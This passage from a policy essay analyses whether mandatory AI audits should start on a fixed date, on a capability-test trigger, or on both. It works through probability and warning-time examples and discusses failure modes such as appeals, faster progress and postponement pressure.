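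The table assumes that the trigger always works. If it works only 60 per cent of the time, the trigger-only rule fails 40 per cent of the time whatever the arrival date, while the combined rule can fail only if arrival is in 2028. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of arrival in 2028 and a 40 per cent chance of each later date. The chance of having audit reports in time is then 80 per cent with the date alone, 60 per cent with the trigger alone and 92 per cent with both. If the chance of arrival is 50 per cent in 2028 and 25 per cent for each later date, the figures are 50, 60 and 80 per cent.

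By this measure, the combination never does worse than either rule alone, because it takes effect at the date or the trigger, whichever comes first. However, early audits and testing cost money, and companies are less certain about when they must comply. The case for combining the two is strongest for measures like audits, which cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

### Where the combination fails

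The early start helps only if there is enough warning:

time to spare = warning time − time taken to recognise the threshold − lead time

In the example, the warning time is eighteen months, the testing body recognises the crossing at once, and the lead time is twelve months, which leaves six months to spare. If officials instead took four months to recognise the crossing, as Anthropic may have done with its own threshold, two months would be left. If a developer then delayed the duty for a year in court, the first reports would appear ten months after transformative AI.

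A legislature could reduce this risk by letting the duty begin on a provisional finding and continue during any appeal. A company that won its appeal would have paid for some unnecessary audits. That would be acceptable for an audit rule but much harder to justify for an order to stop training models, because a company could lose its market position over a wrong finding.

Faster progress also shortens the warning. If AI developed twice as quickly near the end, the eighteen months would shrink to nine, and the first reports would come three months too late even with no dispute. The testing body could set a lower threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. The government could also cut the lead time by training auditors and agreeing their methods in advance. If that reduced it from twelve months to six, the reports would come three months early. This preparation needs its own date, well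 before anyone knows whether the trigger will be met. Flood planners using Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways prepare in a similar way when they reserve land for a barrier they may never build.

The trigger can also weaken the date. Suppose that by 2029 no model has passed the threshold. Companies will argue that the government's own test shows audits aren't needed yet, and ask for a postponement. If the legislature agrees, only the trigger remains, and the legislature will have treated the absence of a warning as proof of safety. The Montreal rule for stopping the 1998 cut made this kind of retreat difficult. An ordinary legislature can usually repeal its own dates by a simple majority, but it could at least require independent advice to be published before any vote to postpone, as Britain does with its carbon budgets.

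We have little evidence from experience of how companies would respond to such plans. The EU's proposed conditional start for its high-risk AI rules also paired a trigger with a latest date, but legislators rejected it in favor of a more certain start date.

Finally, a model might be dangerous because of an ability that nobody thought to test. If transformative AI arrived in 2036 or 2050, audits would already be running and might find the problem. If it arrived in 2028, the trigger would never fire, and the first reports would come eighteen months too late, just as they would under the fixed date alone.
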